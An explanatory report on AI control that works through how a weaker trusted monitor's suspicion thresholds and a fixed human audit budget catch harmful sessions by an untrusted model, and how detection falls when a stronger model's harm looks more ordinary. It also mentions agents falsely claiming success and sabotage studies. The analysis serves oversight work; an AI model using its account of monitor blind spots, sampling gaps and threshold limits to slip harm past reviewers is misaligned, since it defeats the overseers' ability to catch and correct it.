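# Suspicion thresholds and human audit budgets when the monitored AI model becomes stronger

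## How suspicion scores and human audits work together

Companies increasingly give AI models long tasks, such as writing software or running experiments, that no person watches from start to finish. One way to supervise this work uses a second AI model and human reviewers. The model that does the work is the *untrusted model*. It is strong, and its developer cannot rule out that it might act harmfully on purpose. The second model, the *trusted monitor*, is usually weaker, and its developer judges it unlikely to do so. The monitor reads the record of each *session*, one complete run of the untrusted model on a task, and gives it a *suspicion score*, which is higher for more suspicious sessions. Sessions that score at or above the *suspicion threshold* go to human reviewers. An *audit* is a person's examination of one session to decide whether it was harmful. The *audit budget* is the number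 of audits people can do in a period, or that number as a share of all sessions.

Suppose a company chose its suspicion threshold and hired its auditors for one untrusted model, then gave the same work to a much stronger model without changing the monitor or the auditors. The company has to decide whether the old threshold and number of auditors are still adequate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers may need data to answer a closely related question, whether human review keeps pace with AI output. The paper separates oversight demand (how much checking the work needs) from oversight capacity (the expertise, staff and tools available for it). Automation can increase both. AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, all of which may need review, but they also leave extensive logs, which make their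 work easier to audit than the same work by a person.

### From a session to an audit

The monitor is a language model that follows written instructions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests monitors that see only an AI system's outward behaviour, the monitor writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 10. This scale did significantly better than a simpler verdict of "suspicious" or "not suspicious" when only a few false alarms were tolerable, which is the case that matters here. A graded score also lets the company move the threshold later without rebuilding the monitor.

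Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, have their monitors score each session repeatedly as it unfolds, and a session is flagged as soon as one score reaches the threshold. They treat the threshold as a setting that the operator adjusts to match the capacity for human review.

AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. Research in this field made a fixed audit budget a standard constraint, and Pramod and colleagues report that the early work set it at 2% of sessions. As in any inspectorate with a fixed staff, the number of audits is set first, and the aim is to catch as much harm as possible within it.

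### Two overlapping curves

On a chart with suspicion scores along the bottom, the harmless sessions form a bell curve on the left, since most score near their average and few score much higher or lower. The harmful sessions form a second bell curve further to the right, because the monitor usually gives them higher scores. The curves overlap in the middle, where an odd-looking but innocent session and an inconspicuous harmful one can receive the same score. The threshold is a vertical line, and every session to the right of it goes to the auditors.

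The part of the harmless bell beyond the line is the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless sessions that the threshold flags. The part of the harmful bell beyond the line is the *detection rate*, the share of harmful sessions that the threshold flags, before any human error. The *separation*, which statisticians write as d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a normal distribution, the textbook bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

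If both bells are normal and equally wide, two short formulas describe the whole arrangement. Let *t* be the distance of the threshold above the harmless average, in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. Then:

- false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)
- detection rate = Φ(d′ − *t*)

The separation appears only in the formula for the detection rate, so a company can estimate its false-positive rate from everyday work, almost all of which is harmless. To estimate the detection rate, the company needs sessions that it knows are harmful. Real ones are scarce, so it has to create its own. The monitor scores each created session, called a *planted test*, like real work, and the company sees whether it is caught.

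An invented company's untrusted model completes 100,000 sessions a week, and its staff can audit 1,000 of them, which is an audit budget of 1%. The company's figures, here and later in the report, are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured. The example assumes that the monitor scores every session, that the scores are normal with equal spread, and that the separation is 3. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, the threshold has to be higher than about 99% of harmless scores, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The average harmful session scores 3 standard deviations above the harmless average, or 0.67 above the threshold, so Φ(0.67), or 75%, of harmful sessions reach an auditor.

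Lowering the threshold flags more of the harmful sessions, but it also flags more of the harmless ones, because the line on the chart moves left through both bells. The extra harmless sessions fill the auditors' week. The table shows the result for the invented company, still with a separation of 3.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless average) | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Harmless sessions flagged per week |
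|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | about 100 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | about 1,000 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | about 5,000 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | about 10,000 |

The first 1,000 audits bring the detection rate to 75%, but the next 9,000 add only 21 percentage points. A false-positive rate of 10%, the limit that Pramod and colleagues use in their tests, would require ten times the company's present staff. Because human time is scarce, researchers usually start by choosing a tolerable false-positive rate, as *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) does. They then run the weaker monitor on harmless work and set the threshold at the score that yields this rate, ignoring sampling error and tied scores.

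Once staff numbers have fixed the audit budget, the detection rate depends on the separation between the two bell curves. With a separation of 4 instead of 3, the same 1,000 audits would reach 95% of harmful sessions. With a separation of zero, the curves would coincide, and choosing the 1,000 sessions by score would work no better than choosing them at random.

Real scorers can differ this widely on the same material. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding "false successes", cases in which an AI agent claims to have finished a task but has not. If people review the 5% of records that a lightweight statistical detector scores highest, they see 51% of the false successes. With the strongest language-model judge in the comparison, they see 6%, barely more than the 5% that a random draw would find. These figures do not carry over to a monitor that looks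 for sabotage, because false success is not deliberate harm. But they show that an audit budget gives little idea of how much protection it provides when it is stated without a measured detection rate.

### Why nearly every audit finds nothing

Each of the two bell curves shows shares within its own group, which hides how much the groups differ in size. Suppose that 10 of the invented company's 100,000 weekly sessions are harmful. The threshold flags 7.5 of them on average, along with about 990 harmless ones. The monitor therefore catches three quarters of the harmful sessions, but an auditor who opens a flagged session has only about a 1 in 130 chance of finding harm in it. Statisticians call the chance that a flagged session is harmful *precision*. It falls as harm becomes rarer, and people easily confuse it with the detection rate, which is the chance that a harmful session gets flagged.

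A harmful session is about 12 times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly at the threshold, so that score is evidence of harm. But the company has 9,999 harmless sessions for every harmful one. Dividing 9,999 by 12 leaves odds of more than 800 to 1 that a session with that score is harmless.

The audits are still worth doing. If the auditors picked 1,000 sessions at random, regardless of score, they would find an average of one harmful session in ten weeks, whereas the monitor's scores lead them to 75. These *random audits* have a separate use, because they are the only audits that reach sessions below the threshold.

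Pramod and colleagues point out that early control work nominally limited the share of *all* sessions that go to review, while they limit the share of *harmless* sessions. The two limits nearly coincide in deployment, where harm is so rare that nearly all flags fall on harmless sessions, but they can differ widely in a test set. If half of the invented company's sessions were harmful, the same monitor and threshold would flag 500 harmless sessions and 37,500 harmful ones. That is 38 times the budget, and almost 99% of the flags would be correct. Whoever builds a benchmark decides how common harm is in it, and usually makes it far more common than in real use, so Pramod and colleagues decline to report measures that depend on precision. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, for example, half of the flags are correct when reviewers take the top 10% of records, which is possible only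 because at least one record in twenty contains a false success.

The rate of serious harm in practice is hard to establish, but the AI developer Anthropic has published one large count. While investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model runs. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic's own model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search led back to the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. This ratio does not estimate how often models cause harm in ordinary work, because the first scan did not measure suspicion and the search covered a wide mix of tests and training runs. The volume does explain why a model reviewed the transcripts instead of a person, since 9.2 million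 transcripts would take about 177 years at 1,000 audits a week.

### Why the monitor is usually the weaker model

A stronger monitor would tend to separate the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless outputs better, but the strongest model available is normally the untrusted one or a model closely related to it. A developer that is unsure whether a model would do harm on purpose gains little by asking the same model to report harm. The developer has a better argument for trusting a weaker model, which may lack the ability to plan deliberate harm and conceal it throughout testing.

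The monitor also has to be affordable, because it reads everything while the auditors read only 1%. Pramod and colleagues break its cost down into the text it reads and the text it writes, at prices that differ roughly tenfold between small and large models. The cost also depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads. In a session of 50 messages of equal length, a monitor that starts again from the beginning every time a message arrives reads 1,275 messages' worth of text, about 25 times as much as one that reads each message once. Across 100,000 sessions a week, a large model that rereads this way could cost more than the company is willing to spend on supervision.

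Developers respond to the cost partly by leaving some work unscored. A commentary on Anthropic's second Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, both weaker than the company's Mythos 5, check internal use after the fact. They read every item in one category of traffic, a quarter of the items in another, and as little as 0.02% elsewhere. Another automated stage removes false alarms, and about 50 records a week go to human researchers. The detection rate covers only the sessions that the monitor scores, so sampling reduces the share of all harmful sessions that reach an auditor. If the invented company scored a random quarter of its sessions and kept the same threshold, that share would fall from 75% to less than 19%.

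Every number in the invented company's arrangement comes from a *calibration*, a set of measurements made with particular models on particular tasks. The harmless bell shows how this monitor scores this untrusted model's ordinary work, and the harmful bell shows how it scores the model's harmful work, as far as planted tests can imitate it. Both bells depend on the *capability gap*, which is how much stronger the untrusted model is than the monitor on a stated measure. They also depend on many other things about the two models, including how they write and work.

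The software that applies the threshold stores none of this background. Suppose the company's monitor scores sessions from 0 to 100, and harmless sessions average 20 with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold, 2.33 standard deviations above the average, is then a score of about 43. When a stronger model replaces the old one, the software still sends every session that scores 43 or more to the auditors, although the 20, the 10 and the separation of 3 were measured on the old model and any of them may be different for the new one.

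## Turning an audit budget into a suspicion threshold

The invented company calculated its threshold of 43 from an average and a standard deviation, assuming that harmless scores follow a normal distribution. For real scores, that assumption often fails in the far right tail, where the threshold lies. The company can avoid the assumption by collecting scores from ordinary work, ranking them and reading the threshold off the ranking.

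### From ranked scores to a threshold

The company first chooses what to score. Its auditors examine whole sessions, so each session needs one score, but many monitors score every message. Pramod and colleagues use the highest message score in the session. If the company does the same, it has to calibrate its threshold on session maxima too, because any message in a long session could raise a false alarm. If one harmless message in 1,000 reached the threshold, independently of the others, about 5% of harmless 50-message sessions would contain at least one such message.

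Next, the company counts the audits it has available for flagged sessions, after setting aside any it needs for other purposes. In the example, all 1,000 weekly audits go to flagged sessions. Since almost all of the 100,000 sessions are harmless, the company can set the threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless ones.

The monitor then scores a random sample of ordinary sessions. If harm is as rare as in the example, auditors don't need to check the whole sample first, because 10,000 sessions would contain one harmful session on average, which would shift the threshold by at most one place in the ranking. But many unnoticed harmful sessions would fill the top of the ranking and push the threshold too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) analyses this problem for classifiers in general. Mislabelled cases make a standard threshold rule stricter than intended,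 and the paper corrects for this by choosing a threshold lower in the ranking.

With 10,000 harmless scores and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. *FEND* (2026) applies this rule to a detector of synthetic voices on phone calls made by AI systems. It ranks the scores of human voices in one set of recordings, takes the threshold from the ranking and applies it unchanged to a second set. With budgets of 1%, 2% and 5%, the false-positive rate in the second set was within one percentage point of the budget. An error of one point is small for a budget of 5%, but at 1% it could double the auditors' work. *FEND* put all recordings from one call in the same set, so that it did not test the threshold on near-copies of the recordings used to set it. The invented company should likewise keep all sessions from one project in the same set.

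The company measures detection only after setting the threshold, by counting how many planted tests reach it. Lowering the threshold then to catch more would exceed the budget. The measured detection rate has its own margin of error, which is often wide because there are few planted tests.

### A budget on harmless sessions, on all sessions or in hours

Let *N* be the number of sessions in a week, *p* the share that are harmful, *f* the false-positive rate and *D* the detection rate. The expected number of flags is then:

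flags = *N* × [(1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *D*]

The company does not know *p*, and it knows *D* only from planted tests. If it states the budget as a limit on *f*, it can set the threshold without using either value. Pramod and colleagues give this reason for limiting the false-positive rate.

A target for precision, the share of flags that are correct, would not have this advantage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people estimated how likely it was that research had been sabotaged. At a 50% cut-off, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones, so 64% of their flags were correct. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged and people flagged at the same rates, that share would fall to 1.6%. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, since people might judge differently if they knew sabotage was rare.

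A budget on all sessions is simpler to administer. The company could wait until the end of the week and audit the 1,000 sessions with the highest scores, so the number of audits always matches what the staff can handle. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses this kind of budget, limiting the expected number of items that go to people. In that framework, the software classifies the clear cases at both ends of the scale, and people review the items it is least certain about. A suspicion monitor only flags sessions for review, so people audit the ones with the highest scores.

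The drawback is that the effective threshold moves with each week's mix of sessions. Suppose that harmful sessions in the example jumped from 10 to 1,000 in one week. The 1,000 highest scores would then start at about 2.67 standard deviations above the harmless average, up from 2.33, and would include 63% of the harmful sessions instead of the 75% that the company measured earlier. Under a fixed threshold, the same week would bring about 1,740 flags, far more than the staff could audit, but the company would see the jump before anyone opened a session. The company can stay within its audit budget and still see such a jump if it keeps the threshold fixed and, whenever there are too many flags, audits those with the highest scores first.

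Managers usually plan staff time in hours, which is a sensible starting point, but the software needs a false-positive rate. Converting hours into that rate requires an estimate of how long each audit takes. If the company has 500 hours a week and assumes 30 minutes per audit, it can do 1,000 audits. If flagged sessions actually take 45 minutes, it can do only 667. The threshold then has to rise until it flags only 0.67% of harmless sessions, and detection falls from 75% to 70%.

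### How many harmless scores are enough

Suppose the company tests a threshold on 1,000 harmless sessions and 10 of them reach it. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is 1%, but another sample could easily have produced 7 flags or 14. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which means 480 to 1,830 flags a week. With 100 flags in a sample of 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

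The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains how to calculate such an interval exactly. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate at which a sample would produce 10 or fewer flags only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would produce 10 or more only 2.5% of the time.

McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that the margin of error for a rare event should be judged relative to the rate itself. An error of half a percentage point matters little when the rate is 30%, but at 1% it is half of the company's audit budget. As a rough rule, the margin as a share of the rate is 2 divided by the square root of the number of flags in the sample. To know the rate to within a tenth of its value, the company needs about 400 flags, which means 40,000 harmless sessions at a rate of 1% and 400,000 at 0.1%. Once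 a model is in service, the company completes 100,000 sessions a week and can collect enough scores for a 1% rate within days, but before launch it may have only a few hundred test runs.

Small samples also limit what researchers can claim. *FEND* leaves out budgets below 1% because its second set held only 1,324 recordings of human voices. A budget of 0.5% would have allowed about six false alarms, and six in 1,324 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, none of the 49 harmless assignments drew a suspicion of 90% or more, but the paper declines to conclude that such false alarms never happen. If the true rate were 5.9%, a sample of 49 would still contain no such false alarms about one time in 20, and the invented company would get 5,900 flags a week at that rate.

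Another problem with taking the threshold from the same sample is that, if it is set to meet the target exactly, the true false-positive rate will be above the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and in each one set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the harmless cases exceeded it. The true false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Testing the threshold on successive fifths of the data, a common safeguard, did not help.

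Their remedy is to aim lower by a calculated amount. Rank *n* harmless scores from lowest to highest and flag only sessions that score above the *k*-th. If α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, the probability that the true rate exceeds α is at most

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The user takes the smallest *k* that brings this sum below a tolerated risk, such as 5%. For the invented company's budget of 1%, a sample of 1,000 scores would put the threshold just above the fifth-highest, so that only four sample scores exceed it. The true rate would then average about 0.5%, and under the two-curve model detection would be about 66%, not 75%. With 10,000 scores, the threshold would lie just above the 84th-highest and detection would be about 73%. The rule also implies a minimum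 sample, which is 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%, at the same tolerated risk.

Tong and colleagues had medical diagnosis and similar uses in mind, where exceeding the limit can do serious harm. An audit team that receives 1,100 flags can review the 1,000 sessions with the highest scores and leave the rest, so the company may prefer a threshold aimed at exactly 1%. It needs some slack in its audit budget anyway, because even if the true rate were 1%, the weekly number of flags would vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060. All these calculations assume that the sampled sessions are independent of one another and resemble future sessions. Ten thousand sessions from a handful of similar projects contain much less information than ten thousand unrelated ones.

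### Tied scores

The ranking method works well only if the scores are finely graded. A monitor that answers with a whole number from 1 to 10 gives thousands of sessions the same score. Suppose 3% of the invented company's harmless sessions receive a 10. A threshold of 10 would flag about 3,000 sessions a week, and no higher threshold exists. The company can audit only a third of these, so it picks them at random. If 60% of harmful sessions also receive a 10, a third of those reach an auditor, and the detection rate is 20%.

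Pramod and colleagues describe this as a floor under the false-positive rate. If some share of harmless sessions receives the top score, every threshold that flags anything flags at least that share. In one part of their benchmark, a monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless sessions, so its false-positive rate could not fall below 63% unless it flagged nothing.

Asking the monitor several times and averaging the answers can reduce ties. Pramod and colleagues took the mean of five answers from most of their models, which produced scores in steps of 0.2 but required generating five times as much text. They also recommend counting how many different scores a monitor produces. When one of their models used its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never gave a score, the software recorded the lowest possible score. Anyone who looked only at the number of flags might have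 mistaken these missing answers for a lack of suspicious behavior. With one set of instructions, the number of different scores fell from 303 to 10, and the monitor did no better than chance.

### Why a good overall score can mislead

Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a single number that does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a report on methods for interpreting genetic variants, defines this area. Applied to monitoring, it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.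 The area stays the same however rare harm is, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors.

Under the two-curve model, the area equals Φ(d′/√2), so the area determines the separation d′, which determines the detection rate at any given budget. The values in the table are calculated, not measured.

| Area under the ROC curve | Separation (d′) | Detection at a 10% false-positive rate | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
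|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.983 | 3 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 0.998 | 4 | over 99% | 95% | 82% |

A monitor with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 detects about 85% of harmful sessions at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only half at the company's rate of 1%. Small differences in area matter a great deal near the top of the scale. Increasing the area from 0.983 to 0.998 raises detection at the 1% rate by 20 percentage points.

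Medical statisticians have criticised the area on similar grounds. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* recounts the objection that patients do not arrive in pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The area also averages over false-positive rates that no clinic would accept. Some researchers therefore measure only the part of the area up to the highest acceptable rate, but the result can depend strongly on where they set that limit, and comparisons may need more data. A company with a fixed audit budget can more simply compare monitors by their detection rate at that budget.

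The tests by Pramod and colleagues show how far area and detection rate can diverge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had an area of about 0.95 on one group of cases, for which the two-curve model would predict a detection rate of about 84% at a 10% false-positive rate. It detected only 55%, because it gave one whole-number answer per message. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, over the limit, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. On the same group, two other models with identical instructions had areas of 0.88 and 0.86, but the first detected 35% of harmful sessions and the second detected 69%.

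### A benchmark that also measures timing

These results come from about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents working for users, some of which are harmful. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on them and measured recall (the detection rate) at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. They also checked whether the first flag came at a useful moment. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The window is typically ten messages long in one group of cases and two in the other.

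In the group with the longer windows, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts, but only 14% to 50% had their first flag inside the window. Almost all the other first flags came before it. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparatory steps and only one on a transcript with nothing harmful in it so far. Whether an early flag is a problem depends on what the company does with it. An auditor who reads the finished session will see the harm that followed. If the flag stops the session, the auditor has to judge the case from the preparation alone.

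The threshold also affects timing. A higher threshold can delay the first flag until it falls inside the window, but it may miss other sessions altogether. Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold with the best timing after seeing the results. When they set it beforehand using a separate sample of harmless transcripts, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one model in the group with longer windows. Those samples held only 58 or 94 transcripts, depending on the group. For the main monitors in the group with longer windows, a target false-positive rate of 10% produced actual rates between 1.3% and 13%. The monitor with the 1.3% rate detected 54% of harmful transcripts, compared with 86% when the researchers chose its threshold after seeing the results.

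The choice of harmless sessions for calibration also matters. When an agent refused a harmful request at the first sign of harm, most monitors that rated the agent's actions had already flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. The agent had done nothing harmful, so these flags were false positives, and their rate was several times the 10% limit. A company whose calibration sample contains few refusals will underestimate its auditors' workload if refusals are common in real use.

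The benchmark is weaker evidence about how much deliberate harm by an untrusted model would reach the auditors. The researchers constructed its harmful cases, which start with a user or an outside party. A single model wrote the agents' messages and invented the results of their actions. In the group with longer windows, AI models also marked where harm began, and two models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. Pramod and colleagues expect such results to overstate real safety, because real adversaries can be more inventive than a fixed set of cases. The 10% limit is also much looser than most human audit teams could handle. Most monitors had a usable threshold at that limit, but at 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and case group for the researchers' principal model had none.

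## What a stronger model does to a threshold set for a weaker one

Suppose the invented company replaces its untrusted model with a much stronger one but keeps the same monitor and the threshold of 43. The new model's harmless sessions may score higher or lower than the old model's, its harmful sessions may look more like ordinary work, and it may complete more sessions a week. Only experiments can show how large these changes are for a given capability gap. Once we know their size, we can calculate how they affect the detection rate and the auditors' workload, which is easiest to follow one change at a time.

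### Harmless sessions score differently

A stronger model may write more, use other tools or explain its steps less fully, and the monitor may rate this as more or less suspicious even when the work is harmless. Let *a* be the resulting rise in the average harmless score, in standard deviations, while the spread stays the same. The old threshold was *t* standard deviations above the old average, so it is only *t* − *a* above the new one:

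false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − *a*)

If the average suspicion score of the company's harmless sessions rises from 20 to 25, which is half a standard deviation, the threshold of 43 is 1.83 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.33. About 3.39% of harmless sessions then reach the threshold, or 3,390 a week instead of 1,000. If the average falls to 15 instead, the threshold is 2.83 standard deviations above it, and only about 236 harmless sessions a week reach the threshold, which leaves three quarters of the audit budget unused.

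A small rise in harmless scores produces many more false flags because the threshold lies in the thin right tail of the bell curve of harmless scores. The increase is proportionally larger for stricter thresholds. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies the number of false flags by 2.2 if the original false-positive rate was 10%, by 3.4 if it was 1% and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%.

Hospitals have seen a change of this size. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the alert threshold unchanged, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a rise of about half a standard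 deviation in the average score would explain this increase. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

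The drift can also be slow. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that alerts for three conditions became slightly more frequent over the years at one hospital, although the conditions did not become more common and the area under the ROC curve stayed similar. False alarms increased, probably because staff were recording more observations for each patient. A second hospital had no increase. A suspicion monitor could similarly raise more false alarms if the AI model it watches starts leaving longer records.

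There is some direct evidence that a threshold set on one AI model can fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies long dialogues, some of which contained a change scheduled in advance. It reports alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. On these two models respectively, a simple threshold rule raised an alarm in 11 and 16 of the 18 dialogues with a change, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 without one. Another rule, which added up small deviations over time, detected only 6 and 1 of the 18 changes. These samples are very small, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of a model's strength.

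A company is also likely to give a stronger model different tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a filter that judges AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. Its threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. When the researchers changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source material, the filter flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. A company that planned its staffing on the first model's figure would have less than a quarter of the auditors it needed for the second. The strict threshold had also reduced detection of the first model's harmful replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

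When the invented company's flags jump to 3,390, the obvious response is to raise the threshold. With a harmless average of 25, a threshold of about 48 again flags 1% of harmless sessions and brings the workload back to 1,000 audits. But if harmful sessions still average 50, their average is only 0.17 standard deviations above the new threshold, so the detection rate falls from 75% to Φ(0.17), or 57%. The rate falls because the harmless average has risen, reducing the separation between the two averages from 3 to 2.5 standard deviations.

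Leaving the threshold at 43 would be worse than raising it if the auditors took flagged sessions in order of arrival. They would get through 1,000 of the 3,390 and review only 22% of harmful sessions. If they took the highest scores first, they would review 57%, the same as with the higher threshold.

The harmful scores may of course move too. If their average rises by *b* standard deviations, then:

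new separation = d′ + *b* − *a*

Resetting the threshold recovers the full 75% only if *b* is at least as large as *a*. A company that measures only harmless work learns *a* but not *b*.

The same gap in knowledge makes a fall in flags hard to interpret. Suppose the harmless average drops to 15 and flags fall to 236 a week. If harmful sessions still average 50, the threshold of 43 still catches 75% of them, and lowering it to 38 would raise detection to 88% without exceeding the audit budget. If harmful scores fell by the same amount as harmless ones, the old threshold catches only 57%, while most of the auditors' time goes unused. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) describes this ambiguity for language models that check step-by-step solutions. A checker may give fewer false alarms because it has become better at telling good solutions from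 bad ones, or because it flags less of everything. The researchers needed 929 solutions known to be wrong to distinguish these explanations. They found that the checkers had become more lenient and were not measurably better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

### Harmful sessions look more ordinary

Now suppose only the harmful scores change, and the harmless scores stay where they were, with an average of 20. A stronger model might do harm in ways the monitor does not understand, or embed it in work that is otherwise very good. The harmful bell curve then moves left, towards the harmless one, and the separation shrinks.

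The audit budget still allows the company to flag 1% of harmless sessions, so the threshold stays 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. In the formula for the detection rate, only d′ changes:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

The original detection rate was 75% because harmful sessions scored, on average, 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold. With a separation of 2, their average score is 0.33 standard deviations below the threshold, and detection falls to 37%. With a separation of 1, the average is 1.33 below, and detection falls to 9%.

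The company could try to buy back the lost detection with more audits. For 75% of harmful sessions to reach the threshold, it has to lie 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful average, which is d′ − 0.67 above the harmless average. The audit budget then has to cover every harmless session above that point:

budget needed for 75% detection = 1 − Φ(d′ − 0.67)

With a separation of 2, the threshold would have to drop to 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, where it would flag 9.2% of harmless sessions. With a separation of 1, it would have to drop to 0.33 and would flag 37%. The table shows the two-curve model's results for 100,000 sessions a week.

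| Separation (d′) | Average harmful score | Distance from the threshold (standard deviations) | Detection with 1,000 audits | Audits a week needed for 75% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0.67 above | 75% | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 45 | 0.17 above | 57% | about 3,400 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.33 below | 37% | about 9,200 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 0.83 below | 20% | about 20,400 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.33 below | 9% | about 37,000 |

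The required audit budget grows much faster than the detection rate falls. When the separation drops from 3 to 2, detection roughly halves, but restoring it takes more than nine times as many audits. At half an hour per audit, the weekly total rises from 500 hours to 4,600. Lowering the threshold moves it toward the center of the distribution of harmless scores, so each further step flags many more harmless sessions than the last.

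### The model does more work

A faster or more capable model will probably also get more to do. Let *B* be the number of audits a week and *N* the number of sessions. The false-positive rate that the auditors can handle is about *B*/*N*, so the threshold has to satisfy 1 − Φ(*t*) = *B*/*N*. Using Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a distance, the detection rate becomes:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − Φ⁻¹(1 − *B*/*N*))

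If the company's new model completes 300,000 sessions a week and the staff can still do only 1,000 audits, the highest false-positive rate they can handle falls from 1% to 0.33%. The threshold must then rise from 2.33 to 2.71 standard deviations above the harmless average. Detection falls from 75% to 61% with a separation of 3, and from 37% to 24% with a separation of 2.

Extra sessions therefore reduce detection less than a loss of separation does. With the separation still at 3, the number of sessions would have to grow about 23-fold, to 2.3 million a week, before detection fell to 37%, the same rate as when the separation drops to 2. Extra sessions also take fewer additional audits to offset. If the number of sessions triples, tripling the audits to 3,000 a week would bring detection back to 75%. If the separation has also fallen to 2, the two increases multiply, and the company would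 need about 27,700 audits a week. These figures assume that each audit takes as long as before, but a stronger model's sessions may be longer.

### Resetting the threshold restores the workload, not the detection rate

In all three cases, the company can get back to 1,000 flags a week by scoring a fresh sample of ordinary sessions and choosing a new threshold from the ranked scores. But because this procedure uses only the scores of harmless sessions, it sets the false-positive rate without measuring how many harmful sessions score above the new threshold.

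The next table shows what the company would see each week after resetting the threshold this way, if one session in 10,000 is still harmful and auditors recognise every harmful session they open.

| Situation | Flags | Harmful sessions found | Harmful sessions missed | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, separation 3 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Harmless scores half a standard deviation higher | 1,000 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 57% |
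| Separation 2 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 37% |
| Separation 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 300,000 sessions, separation 3 | 1,000 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 61% |
| 300,000 sessions, separation 2 | 1,000 | 7.1 | 22.9 | 24% |

The number of flags is the same in every row. When only the separation changes, the company has no reason to adjust its threshold, which still produces about 1,000 flags. A fall in separation from 3 to 1 removes six or seven harmful sessions from that total, too few to notice in a count that varies by chance between about 940 and 1,060.

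The number of harmful sessions that auditors find is a better signal, but it can also mislead. If it drops from 7.5 a week to 0.9, managers may conclude that the new model behaves better than the old one. In the last row, where the model does three times as much work and its harm is harder to see, auditors find almost as many harmful sessions as before, but the number they miss rises from 2.5 a week to nearly 23.

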